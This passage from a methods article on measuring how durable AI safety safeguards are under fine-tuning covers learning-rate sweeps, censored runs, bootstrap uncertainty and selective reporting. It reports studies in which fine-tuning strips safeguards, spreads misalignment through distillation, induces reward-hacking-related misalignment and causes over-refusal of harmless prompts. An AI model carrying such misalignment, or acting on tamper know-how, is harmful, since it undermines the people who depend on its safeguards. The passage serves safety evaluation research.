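| Learning-rate sensitivity | Average of *e* minus its lowest value | The choice of learning rate matters a lot or a little |

The first summary comes from fitting a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the effect against the logarithm of the learning rate:

*e*(η) = E / (1 + (η₅₀/η)ʰ)

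E is the height at which the curve levels off, and *h* sets its steepness. With E = 60 points, *h* = 2 and η₅₀ = 10⁻⁴, the effect is 5.5 points at 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, 30 at 10⁻⁴ and 54.5 at 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. The same formula works with steps in place of learning rates.

Pharmacologists distinguish a drug's potency, which is high if a small dose works, from its efficacy, the largest effect it can have. η₅₀ measures only potency. A method whose curve levels off at 6 points can have the same η₅₀ as one that levels off at 60, so a report should also give E. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) draws the same distinction for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations. The paper compares the midpoints of fitted curves in two settings and gives a confidence interval for the difference.

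A logistic curve that fits an average very well can fit individual runs badly. In *EdgeBench* (2026), five models learned from practice for 12 hours, and their average scores over 134 tasks followed a logistic curve in log time with an R² of at least 0.997. The fit was worse when the average covered fewer tasks. A team should therefore plot every run against the fitted curve.

The number of steps to a threshold depends on the learning rate, so a sweep gives one value per rate. A noisy checkpoint can cross the threshold by chance, and this is less likely to distort the result if a crossing counts only when the next checkpoint is also past the threshold. The number of steps can still vary a lot between seeds, as in the model-organism experiments, which had factor-of-four error bars.

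When learning rates are evenly spaced on a log scale, the average over the range is the sum of the values, with the first and last halved, divided by the number of gaps between rates. This gives every factor of ten in learning rate the same weight. For a claim about ordinary developers, the average should instead weight each rate by how often they use it, if that is known.

The maximum under a capability limit is the worst case described in the earlier section on capability loss. Choosing the highest of many noisy results inflates this maximum.

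Learning-rate sensitivity comes from research on pretraining. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, wanted to study why large training runs become unstable without paying for large runs. They found that small models show two of the same instabilities at high learning rates. They summarised each curve of final loss against learning rate as

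sensitivity = average over η of [min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ*]

where ℓ(η) is the final loss on held-out text, ℓ₀ is the loss before training and ℓ* is the lowest loss in the range. Capping each loss at ℓ₀ stops one exploded run from dominating the average. They used seven rates from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.3, and found that normalising two inputs to the attention mechanism greatly reduced sensitivity, although it still grew with model size.

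The safety version in the table replaces the loss with *e*. A method that produces 50% harmful answers at every learning rate has a sensitivity of zero, so a low sensitivity doesn't mean a method is safe. Wortsman and colleagues also warn that the measure loses its meaning if a method changes what the learning rate does. For example, a defence that shrinks every update only moves the curve to the right.

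### Summaries of peaked curves

In the earlier invented table, the undefended model's rise in harmful answers was 5, 20, 45, 60 and 30 points at five increasing learning rates. This curve reaches half its maximum twice, once on the way up and once on the way down. A logistic curve can't fall after rising, so fitting one to these points gives a plateau of about 45, well below the real peak of 60.

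The average over the range counts the fall in harm at the highest learning rate as safety, even though harm fell because that run broke the model. The average is 35.6 points for this curve, but would be 39.4 if harm had stayed at 60 at that rate. Sensitivity has a similar problem, since it doesn't distinguish low harm caused by weak training from low harm caused by a broken model.

The number of steps to a threshold can still be a useful measure when a curve peaks, but it records only the first crossing. In the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, harmfulness often rose in the first two epochs and then fell. A model that crossed the threshold during that rise would count as having failed, even if its harmfulness later fell. This is appropriate for claims about attackers, but not for claims about developers who train to the end.

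The maximum under a capability limit is the best summary for curves with a peak, provided the sweep includes settings close to the peak. Before computing the other summaries, a team can discard the runs that exceed the capability limit. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) did something similar in a steering experiment, where the researchers decided in advance to report the slope over only the doses that kept the model coherent. As the dose increased, misaligned answers rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. At higher doses the measured rate fell because few coherent answers remained, although 87% of the coherent answers at the next dose were misaligned. The fall didn't affect the main result because the slope excluded those doses.

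### Runs that never reach the threshold

Some runs end before the effect reaches the threshold. If such a run stops at step 1,000, we know only that its time to failure is more than 1,000 steps. Statisticians call this value censored. For example, if three of a method's five seeds reach the threshold at 300, 420 and 650 steps and the other two don't reach it within 1,000, those two times are censored at 1,000 steps.

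| Treatment of the two surviving runs | Result |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | Average of 457 steps |
| Record them as 1,000 | Average of 674 steps |
| Record them as "more than 1,000" | Median of 650 steps |

Leaving out the two runs that had not failed by step 1,000 discards the runs in which the safeguard worked best and understates the average time to failure. Recording them as 1,000 also understates it, though the resulting 674 is correct as the average number of steps without failure within the first 1,000. The median is 650 however long those two runs would have lasted. If most runs survive all 1,000 steps, the median can only be given as "more than 1,000 steps".

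When runs stop at different lengths, a team can use the Kaplan–Meier method from medical research. At each failure, the team multiplies the estimated survival rate by the share of runs still being observed that did not fail. Suppose one of five runs fails at 300 steps, a second is stopped at 400 before failing, a third fails at 650 and two last to 1,000. The estimate falls to 4/5 at step 300, when the stopped run still counts, and to 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%, at step 650, when only three runs are still being observed.

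This method assumes that the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to how close it was to failing. Stopping a run because the model had begun to produce gibberish breaks that assumption, so the report should list such runs separately.

The same problem affects curve fitting. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025), a study of how small networks learn arithmetic, fitted logistic curves to learning curves and left out the roughly 15% for which the fit failed. In a safety sweep, the curves that can't be fitted may be the flat ones, where the safeguard never failed. Reporting these as "η₅₀ above the highest rate tested" is better than leaving them out.

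### Two defences whose curves cross

The next table gives invented results for two defences, P and Q, after 1,000 steps at five learning rates. Each cell shows the rise in harmful answers, then the capability loss, both in percentage points.

| Learning rate | Defence P | Defence Q |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 2 / 0 | 8 / 0 |
| 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 / 1 | 18 / 1 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10 / 3 | 26 / 3 |
| 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 50 / 8 | 30 / 9 |
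| 10⁻³ | 56 / 30 | 32 / 35 |

P holds well and then fails suddenly. Q leaks from the start but never gets as bad. The summaries disagree about which is better (the step counts come from checkpoints saved during the same runs):

| Summary | P | Q | Better defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate at half effect | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | P |
| Steps to a 20-point rise, at 10⁻⁴ | More than 1,000 | 600 | P |
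| Steps to a 20-point rise, at 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 300 | 400 | Q |
| Average over the range | 23.3 | 23.5 | Neither |
| Maximum, capability loss up to 5 points | 10 | 26 | P |
| Maximum, capability loss up to 10 points | 50 | 30 | Q |
| Learning-rate sensitivity | 22.4 | 14.8 | Q |

All of these numbers are correct. P does better by a factor of six on the half-effect rate, but half of P's plateau is about 28 points and half of Q's is about 16, so the measure compares different amounts of harm. The tie in the averages depends on the badly damaged models at 10⁻³. If the sweep had ended at 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, the averages would have been 13.3 for P and 21.0 for Q.

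A plot of the two curves shows that the claim "P is safer than Q" is false unless it specifies a range of learning rates. P protects better up to 10⁻⁴, Q limits the harm better from 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, and the curves cross somewhere in between, at about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ if both are straight there. A developer who uses Qwen Cloud's default of 10⁻⁴ should prefer P. At the 2 × 10⁻⁴ that Zhang and colleagues found useful for LoRA, P has probably lost its advantage, and a few more runs near the crossing would show whether it has. Q is better against an attacker who accepts a 10-point loss of capability, but it is hardly a durable safeguard, because harmful answers still rise by 30 points.

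### A comparison that changes after the first epoch

Curves can also cross as training length changes. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's traits from data that look harmless. They made each teacher by fine-tuning a chat model on bad answers from one of twelve narrow datasets, one for each combination of three topics (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). Misalignment spread easily between topics but less easily between tasks.

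The students started from the original, well-behaved model and learned from the misaligned teachers in three ways:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the student imitates the teacher's answers.
- In off-policy distillation, it trains on the same answers but learns the teacher's probability for every possible next token.
- In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, and the teacher only scores the tokens the student chose.

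For the first two methods, a judge model removed any answer that looked misaligned beforehand. All three methods used the same 240 prompts, batch size and number of steps. Askin and colleagues also swept six learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ separately for each method and reported each method's best run, which avoids the bias of a single shared rate. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over all teachers. The Qwen3-14B averages are calculated from the paper's results for each task.

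| Student and method | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 31.9 | 33.0 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, on-policy | 34.8 | 40.8 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, off-policy | 40.2 | 43.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, supervised | 25.1 | 30.5 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, on-policy | 34.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, off-policy | 40.8 | 40.1 | 40.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning and off-policy distillation had levelled off by the second epoch, while on-policy distillation kept rising through the third. Askin and colleagues report that on-policy distillation levels off after the third epoch, but they trained for only three. Their evidence is that its gains shrank from 6.0 points to 1.4 on Llama.

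Stopping after one epoch would have led to different conclusions. On Llama, on-policy distillation was on average only 2.9 points worse than supervised fine-tuning after one epoch, and the two were nearly equal for teachers misaligned on tutoring (44.9% and 45.1%). By the third epoch, the average gap had grown to 8.7 points and the tutoring gap to 11.7. On-policy distillation also looked clearly safer than off-policy distillation after one epoch, by 5.4 points on Llama and 6.7 on Qwen. By the third epoch, that gap had shrunk to 1.3 points on Llama and slightly reversed on Qwen.

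The number of steps needed to reach a threshold would summarise this result well. With a threshold of 40% on Llama, off-policy distillation crosses during the first epoch and on-policy distillation during the second. Supervised fine-tuning has not crossed by the end of the third epoch, so its value is censored there.

The epoch-1 figures come from three-epoch runs and may not match the results of one-epoch training, for which a higher learning rate might be chosen. If these runs used linear decay, as the paper's other fine-tuning did, the first epoch supplied 56% of the total learning rate and the third only 11%, which could explain part of the levelling off.

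The ranking of the two distillation methods is uncertain. Another table in the paper reverses their order for both Llama and Qwen, with final Llama averages of 41.2% for on-policy and 39.9% for off-policy. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. It is much more certain that supervised fine-tuning transferred the least misalignment, since it did so in every version by at least 6 points.

### Four layers of uncertainty

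To judge whether a gap between two curves is real, a team has to consider how much each point could have moved for irrelevant reasons. This variation has at least four sources.

The choice of prompts affects the measured misalignment rate. Askin and colleagues had a judge model rate how much room each prompt left for a coherent but misaligned answer, and prompts with more room produced higher misalignment rates after fine-tuning. A test made up mostly of open-ended questions would therefore make every method look worse.

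Sampling adds a second source of variation, because a model usually picks each word partly at random and so can refuse a request once and comply the next time. The training seed adds a third, since training with a different seed produces a different model.

The judge is harder to deal with because its errors don't average out. Suppose the true rates of bad answers for two methods are 40% and 30%, and the judge catches 80% of them. The measured rates are then 32% and 24%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. If the second method also changes the model's style so that the judge catches 95% of its bad answers, the measured rates are 32% and 28.5%, and the gap shrinks to 3.5 points. More prompts or seeds would only make these wrong figures more precise. People or a second judge need to check a sample of answers from each method.

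Changing the cut-off for a bad answer is an easy partial check. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeated its main evaluation with cut-offs from 50 to 90. The misalignment rates changed, but the pattern before and after fine-tuning stayed the same for all three tasks and four models.

### How much trivial changes matter

Fraser and colleagues (2025), the source of the earlier example of a nine-point gap between seeds, measured several of these layers separately. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on an equal-sized sample of Alpaca, with five seeds for each pairing of model and dataset. They tested each epoch's checkpoint on 440 unsafe requests at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token, and at 0.7, where it picks partly at random.

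They first ran the same test five times on the same model. The scores varied enough that a lucky or unlucky run could change a researcher's interpretation, and they generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. When asked for an insult about Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user in one run and wrote a racist insult in another.

Different training seeds add to this. If each answer were an independent coin flip weighted to the average compliance rate, the highest and lowest of five scores would be nine points apart only about 1% of the time. Real answers vary less, because a model treats many requests the same way every time. But the nine-point gap was the widest among twenty combinations of model, dataset and epoch, so chance may still explain part of it.

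Llama's average harmfulness was always higher at temperature 0.7 than at 0, while Mistral showed no clear difference. The ranges across seeds overlapped, so a team that ran Llama with only one seed could have concluded that a higher temperature made the model safer.

When Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, harmfulness rose far less than it did with the original answers. Most of the increase with the original answers therefore came from their new content rather than from the fine-tuning process itself.

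The study's error bands run from the lowest to the highest of five results, which makes them hard to compare with those in other papers. For the same underlying variation, such a band covers on average about 1.7 standard deviations with three seeds, 2.3 with five and 3.1 with ten, so using more seeds makes the results look noisier. Plotting individual points or reporting a standard deviation avoids this. All the runs used the same learning rate, and the spread could be wider at a rate where the response is changing quickly.

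### Resampling runs, then prompts

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from existing data. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) introduces a version for models trained with several seeds and tested on the same examples. A team can use it to compare two fine-tuning methods.

1. Train both methods with the same set of seeds, so that each seed gives both the same order of examples. Test every model on the same prompts.
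2. Draw seeds at random with replacement until there are as many as before. For each seed drawn, take the whole run from both methods, with all its checkpoints. If the same seeds were used at every learning rate, take the runs at all rates together.
3. Draw prompts with replacement in the same way. Use this one set of prompts for every run and both methods.
4. Recalculate both curves, the chosen summary for each, and the difference between them.
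5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

The same repetitions show how uncertain a crossing is. If P and Q cross in 97% of them, always at a learning rate between 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, the team can report that percentage and range.

Step 3 uses one draw of prompts for all the runs because they were all tested on the same prompts. Drawing new prompts for each run would treat an unusually hard test as bad luck that averages out over runs, even though it affected them all.

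Sellam and colleagues showed that a test can make a difference look more significant than it is when it ignores a source of variation. They compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, using 25 pretraining runs for each and test sentences covering 60 occupations. Resampling only the runs gave a p-value of 0.005 for the difference, and resampling only the occupations gave 0.053. Resampling both gave 0.132, so the difference could easily be chance.

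Pairing models can reveal an effect that is hard to see when their score ranges overlap. In another comparison, the bias score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across the original models and from 0.0 to 0.4 after extra training to reduce bias. Each treated model started from one of the originals, and comparing each with its own starting point showed an average fall of 0.162 (p = 0.001). Two fine-tuning runs that share only a seed have less in common than these pairs, so pairing them will usually help less.

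The bootstrap works poorly with very few seeds. With three seeds, the run-to-run part of its standard error is about 18% too small on average, and with one there is nothing to resample. A learning rate with a single run should be plotted as a point without an error bar, since an error bar based on prompts alone would understate the uncertainty.

### Why more prompts can't replace more seeds

Suppose each method has R runs tested on N shared prompts with K answers per prompt. If the shared prompts are equally hard for both methods, their difficulty cancels out of the comparison, and

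variance of the difference ≈ 2σₛ²(1 − ρ)/R + 2σₐ²/(R × N × K)

Here σₛ is the standard deviation between seeds, σₐ is the standard deviation between answers to the same prompt, and ρ is the correlation between paired runs. N appears only in the second term, so adding prompts doesn't reduce the first. The table uses σₛ = 4 points, σₐ = 30 points and K = 3.

| Design | Standard error of the difference |
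|---|---|
| 3 unpaired seeds per method, 240 prompts | 3.4 points |
| 3 unpaired seeds per method, 2,400 prompts | 3.3 points |
| 6 unpaired seeds per method, 240 prompts | 2.4 points |
| 3 paired seeds with ρ = 0.5, 240 prompts | 2.5 points |

Using ten times as many prompts barely reduces the error, while doubling the number of seeds cuts it by nearly a third. Pairing runs needs no extra training, and it reduces the error about as much as doubling the seeds if the paired runs are as similar as assumed.

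An analysis that pools all the answers from several runs can hide this limit. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on made-up documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping that learning to reward hack would then do less harm to its wider behaviour. The model became more misaligned instead. They noticed that the error bars in their main figure were based on test results pooled across runs, which can understate the variation between runs, so they repeated the analysis with one score per run.

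The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, and the five without scored between 0.25 and 0.36. There are 126 ways to divide nine scores into groups of four and five, and only the actual division gives a difference this large. The p-value is therefore 1/126, or 0.008, the smallest possible with that many runs. With three runs per method, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1, regardless of how many prompts are used to test each run.

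Running more seeds requires more training, which may mean testing fewer models. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to keep this trade-off in mind when comparing a paper with one run for each of five models to a paper with five runs of one model. They consider some estimate of the uncertainty necessary for a claim that one model or defence is safer than another.

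## Selective reporting and what a full report contains

A team can run its experiments honestly and report every number correctly, yet still mislead readers through its choice of which settings to run and which results to put in the main table. The team usually has an innocent reason for each choice.

### How a favourable setting gets into the paper

A team developing a defence may spend weeks adjusting its learning rate and other settings because the first versions don't work. The baseline, often ordinary fine-tuning, works immediately, so nobody adjusts it. When the paper compares the two, readers can't separate the benefit of the defence from the benefit of tuning. Many LoRA variants appeared to outperform their baselines because of this uneven tuning.

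Researchers also tend to test a defence at the training strength they built it for. That is a sensible first test, but a defence can pass it and still fail under slightly stronger training. For example, the defences that *TamperBench* tuned for weak attackers failed against attacks at full strength.

A team that expects a certain result will often keep trying settings until one produces it, then stop. If luck alone produces a favourable result at one setting in ten, a team that tries up to ten settings has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one. If the paper reports only the last setting, readers will think the first attempt succeeded.

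Copying an earlier paper's settings is the hardest of these habits to criticise, since it makes results comparable. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) note in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* that researchers often take their grid values from well-known papers and leave out the reasons. If the first team chose an unusually harmful or harmless learning rate, every later team that copies it will reproduce the result without testing whether it holds at other rates.

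### Best-of-many inflation

Suppose a team tests 40 settings of a defence on 100 prompts each, and every setting has a true harmful-answer rate of 50%. The standard error of each measured rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. The lowest of 40 independent results is on average 2.16 standard errors below the true rate, so the best setting will appear to produce about 39% harmful answers. If the team runs a baseline with the same true rate once, the defence will seem to reduce harmful answers by about 11 points on average.

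| Settings tried | Expected error of the best result, in standard errors | With 100 prompts | With 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 points | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 points | 3.8 points |
| 40 | 2.16 | 10.8 points | 5.4 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 points | 6.3 points |

Most of the distortion from selective reporting comes from the first few settings tried, so even an informal search over five learning rates matters. Using the same prompts for every setting reduces the problem somewhat, because an unusually easy set of prompts helps all the settings equally. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 across settings, the 10.8 points fall to about 7.6.

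As with a worst-case search, the team should retest with new prompts and new seeds and report the new result as the main one. New prompts alone remove only some of the luck. If results also vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of 40 will look about 13.8 points too good. Retesting the same model on new prompts removes about 8.4 of those points. The other 5.4 come from a lucky training run, and only retraining with a new seed removes them.

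If the new result is disappointing, the team can't use its scores on the new prompts to choose another setting, because those prompts would then be part of the search. It would need a third set of prompts to test that setting.

### What an untuned baseline hides

Kim and colleagues, whose work on safer settings the first section covered, also compared their tuned models with several defences. This table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The unsafe-answer rates come from 520 harmful prompts, and an answer counted as safe if it contained any phrase from a list of refusals. MT-Bench scores general helpfulness from 1 to 10.

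| Method | Uses extra safety data | Unsafe answers, Dolly | Unsafe answers, Alpaca | MT-Bench, Dolly | MT-Bench, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default fine-tuning | No | 15.96% | 18.46% | 4.46 | 4.98 |
| Best settings found | No | 4.62% | 8.08% | 4.89 | 4.67 |
| Rehearsal | Yes | 4.81% | 9.81% | 4.30 | 4.97 |
| A-GEM | Yes | 0.58% | 2.31% | 3.81 | 4.16 |
| Weight averaging | No | 2.70% | 3.08% | 4.33 | 5.38 |

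Rehearsal mixes safety examples into the training data. It seems to cut unsafe answers by 11 points compared with default fine-tuning on Dolly, but it has no advantage over well-tuned ordinary fine-tuning. A paper that proposed rehearsal and used the default baseline could have credited the safety data with a gain that better settings produce without that data.

A-GEM, which adjusts each update so that it doesn't increase the error on stored safety examples, still beats the tuned baseline on safety but is less helpful. The last method, Kim and colleagues' own, keeps a running average of the weights, starting from the original model. Its advantage on Dolly is 13.3 points (69 prompts) over the default baseline but only 1.9 points (10 prompts) over the tuned one.

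Testing whether rehearsal adds nothing would require tuning it as thoroughly as the baseline. Kim and colleagues do not report doing this, so rehearsal at its best settings might be safer than either model in the table.

The paper's tuned results also need the correction from the previous section. It doesn't give the number of settings tried, the rule for choosing the best one or the variation between seeds. Suppose the search covered 20 settings, each with a true rate of 6% and tested on 520 prompts. The lowest measured rate would be about 1.9 points too low on average, or somewhat less because all the settings shared the same prompts. An error of that size can't explain a fall from 16% to 4.6%, but it could easily change whether rehearsal or the tuned baseline ranks first, since they differ by one prompt on Dolly.

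The default baseline may have been unusually weak. Kim and colleagues say they took their default settings from the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, but they used a total batch size of 16 (8 on each of two GPUs). Qi and colleagues used 128 in their main benign-data runs and found more harm at 16 in their grid. Part of the gain from tuning may therefore come from moving back toward the official recipe.

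Better settings also helped much less on some other tests. On WildJailbreak, which disguises harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers fell from 57.5% to 48.9% for Llama-2, from 83.1% to 66.7% for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 80.0% to 65.7% for Phi-3. All three tuned models did worse on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, by 5 to 9 points, so some of the safety gain may come from refusing too much.

Kim and colleagues also trained on ten examples designed to make a model unconditionally obedient. The model gave unsafe answers 45.8% of the time at the default settings and 0% at the best ones. This result is useful for a provider who controls the settings of its fine-tuning service, but it would be poor evidence of a durable safeguard, since anyone who wants the model to obey can use the default settings.

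Other researchers think the loss of safety has causes beyond poor settings. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) develop a theory of the limits on how well fine-tuning can preserve safety while adding a skill. In their theory, the similarity between datasets affects the trade-off. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that the gradients for safety and for the task often pull the weights in opposing directions. Both views can be right, since a conflict between gradients could make some loss unavoidable on a particular dataset, while the settings determine how large the loss becomes. In either case, a defence should have to beat ordinary fine-tuning at its best settings.

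### Two defences and their retests

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reexamined two early defences in 2024. One, RepNoise, trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful material into noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their main tests used learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁵, 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵, and they acknowledged that higher rates could break the defence.

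The original RepNoise code presented the training examples in a fixed order and always chose the model's most likely next token, so every repeat gave the same result. In a retest, researchers kept the published settings but shuffled the examples and trained with five different seeds, and these changes alone could make RepNoise fail.

The other defence was TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues called the first method robust under the tests they considered. They had tested it against 28 attacks of up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. The retest used four of the original configurations, all with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for 1,000 steps, and added two that kept both values. Both new configurations warmed up the learning rate over 100 steps and then lowered it along a cosine curve, and one also used different training text. The researchers found that small changes like these, or a different implementation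 of the same training, could greatly reduce the measured protection. A sweep over learning rates and steps alone might not have revealed this, so the schedule and the software version belong in the report too.

### When the search range decides the winner

Cooper and colleagues show that two careful searches can lead to different conclusions. They repeated a well-known comparison of optimisers on an image-recognition task, searching over learning rates but leaving Adam's other settings at their defaults. Adam did worse than SGD (plain gradient descent on batches). When they also tuned ε, a constant that Adam adds to the denominator of its update, the difference disappeared. A very large ε outweighs the part of the denominator that depends on the gradients, so Adam behaves much like SGD with momentum.

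Both searches included error bars, but these couldn't reveal the problem because they only show how much the results would vary if someone repeated the same search, not how they would change with a different search range. The choice between the invented defences P and Q in the previous section also depended on the range.

To make this precise, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon that can choose any search range and discard any results, as long as its work takes no more than an expected time *t*. A way of drawing conclusions protects against the demon if

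not (◊ₜ B*p* and ◊ₜ B¬*p*)

Here B*p* means that readers conclude *p*, for example "P is safer than Q", and ◊ₜ means that the demon can make this happen within its budget. The formula rules out methods under which readers could conclude *p* from one search and the opposite from another.

Cooper and colleagues also propose a practical version, in which a team runs R groups of K random settings and draws a conclusion only if every group supports it. They relaxed this rule in their own test. They trained 600 models, 200 for each of three optimisers, then drew small samples of the results 10,000 times and recorded the majority verdict each time. About 79% of the verdicts were that SGD was no better than Adam, which is enough to accept that conclusion if the required agreement is 75%, but not if it is 80%.

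Their guarantee is only that different groups will reach consistent conclusions, and it holds only if the ranges that researchers might reasonably choose are fairly similar. If every plausible range omits the learning rates where a defence fails, all the groups will agree on the wrong answer. Cooper and colleagues therefore recommend including settings where performance begins to get worse, which matches the earlier advice to extend a safety sweep until general capability declines.

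### The expected result for a given number of trials

A maximum means little unless readers know how many trials produced it. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, suggest plotting the expected best result against the number of trials. The same calculation gives the most harmful result that an attacker could expect from *n* random settings:

expected worst case = Σ over *v* of *v* × [F(*v*)ⁿ − F(*v*⁻)ⁿ]

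F(*v*) is the share of completed runs with a harm rate of at most *v*, and F(*v*⁻) is the share with a rate below *v*. The calculation needs no extra training. If five runs gave harm rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, the expected worst case would be 30% for one trial, 38% for two and 45.8% for five.

The last figure is below 50%, even though the worst of the team's five trials was 50%. This is because the formula treats the trials as draws with replacement, so the 50% run might never be drawn. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) prove in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low, and they derive an unbiased alternative. For two trials, the alternative averages the higher result over every pair of different runs, which gives 40% instead of 38%. Low estimates are a particular problem in a durability test because they make the safeguard look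 stronger. Both calculations also assume that the team chose its settings at random, so they don't apply to an adaptive search.

Plotting this curve for two defences can show that which one is better depends on how many settings an attacker tries. Suppose defence A allows 5% harmful answers at nine settings out of ten and 60% at the tenth, while defence B allows 20% at all ten. The expected worst case for B is 20% however many trials are run. For A it is 10.5% after one trial, 19.9% after three and 40.8% after ten. A is therefore better against accidents, but B is better against anyone who tries more than three settings.

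Dodge and colleagues found similar reversals in ordinary machine learning. They compared two text classifiers, with 50 random trials each. Logistic regression was better for budgets of fewer than ten trials, and a neural network was better for larger ones. They also estimated that matching one published result by random search would take 55 trials and 18 days on a GPU, although the original paper mentioned no search.

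They also give a rule for comparing methods with unequal tuning budgets. If the method with fewer trials wins, the conclusion stands, because more tuning could only have helped it, but if the other method wins, its extra trials might be the reason. So if a defence tuned over 50 settings beats a baseline run once, that result doesn't establish that the defence is better. Equal numbers of trials don't guarantee a fair comparison either, because researchers may have used years of experience to narrow the search range for a familiar method.

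Few papers reported enough to apply this rule. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference. Of these, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% reported the search bounds. The survey is old and doesn't cover safety research.

### Specification curves

A specification curve shows how a result depends on every combination of reasonable choices. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson published the standard account in 2020. The upper panel plots the effect for each combination as a point, ordered from smallest to largest. Each row of the lower panel represents one option, such as a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, and has a mark under every point that used it. An option matters little if its marks are spread evenly, but the finding depends on it if they cluster under the largest effects.

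*Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) applied this to a published software study. Only a small share of the combinations gave an outcome similar to the original. The lower panel showed that how time was modelled strongly influenced the outcome, while the choice between two statistical estimation methods had almost no effect. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) reran a comparison of optimisers with the same approach and found that the conclusion was highly sensitive to the learning rate.

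A fine-tuning study with seven learning rates, three training lengths, two schedules, two judges and two cut-offs for a harmful answer has 168 combinations. These require only 42 training runs, because the team can score the same answers with both judges and both cut-offs. Including every judge and cut-off therefore takes little extra work.

The plot becomes hard to read with many more combinations. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) had to divide 960 combinations for one social science study among six plots. *IPMAN* (2026) argues that current displays encourage readers to look at the spread of estimates, when the main purpose should be to find out which choices matter. Readers of a safety sweep could similarly focus on the share of points that show harm, even though that share depends on which learning rates the team included. A specification curve also loses the order of the learning rates,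 so it should accompany the dose-response curve and not replace it.

### Registering the range in advance

Before training, a team can publish a time-stamped plan that states its sweep range, number of runs, capability limit and rule for choosing the main result. Readers can then check whether the team changed any of these after seeing the outcome.

A team should register a range of learning rates and a rule for extending it, because registering a single rate isn't enough. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) points out that even a preregistered study follows only one path through the possible choices, and it proposes reporting the results for all reasonable hyperparameters. For example, a team could commit to raising the learning rate by half an order of magnitude at a time until general capability has fallen by 10%. This lets the team respond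 to surprises without deciding case by case. It can still run unplanned experiments if it labels them.

### What small laboratories can claim

Requiring a full sweep for every safety finding could keep less well-funded laboratories from publishing, though a sweep sometimes needs only modest computing. Kim and colleagues report that one epoch on Dolly took about 45 minutes on two RTX A6000 GPUs, so 24 runs would take 18 hours. But they also describe grid search as potentially prohibitive, and a model ten times larger would need roughly ten times the computing.

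A laboratory that can't run a sweep can make a narrower claim. Reviewers should not ask for 40 runs to support an existence claim, for example. For durability, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* suggests the ratings of domestic safes as a model. A TL-15 safe resists an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and buyers don't expect it to resist everything. A small team could write that its safeguard "withstood 500 steps of LoRA at three learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, with two seeds". Casper and colleagues describe a gap between claimed and independently tested durability. That gap would have misled fewer people if developers had worded their claims this way.

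The wording should also specify the kind of tampering. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* notes that people who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts or internal representations without training it.

Narrow claims help only if they stay narrow when other people repeat them. Readers who see only the abstract will miss a learning-rate range given in an appendix, so the range belongs in the abstract, next to the result. A small team can also release its code and checkpoints so that a better-funded group can extend the sweep without starting again.

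### A reporting table

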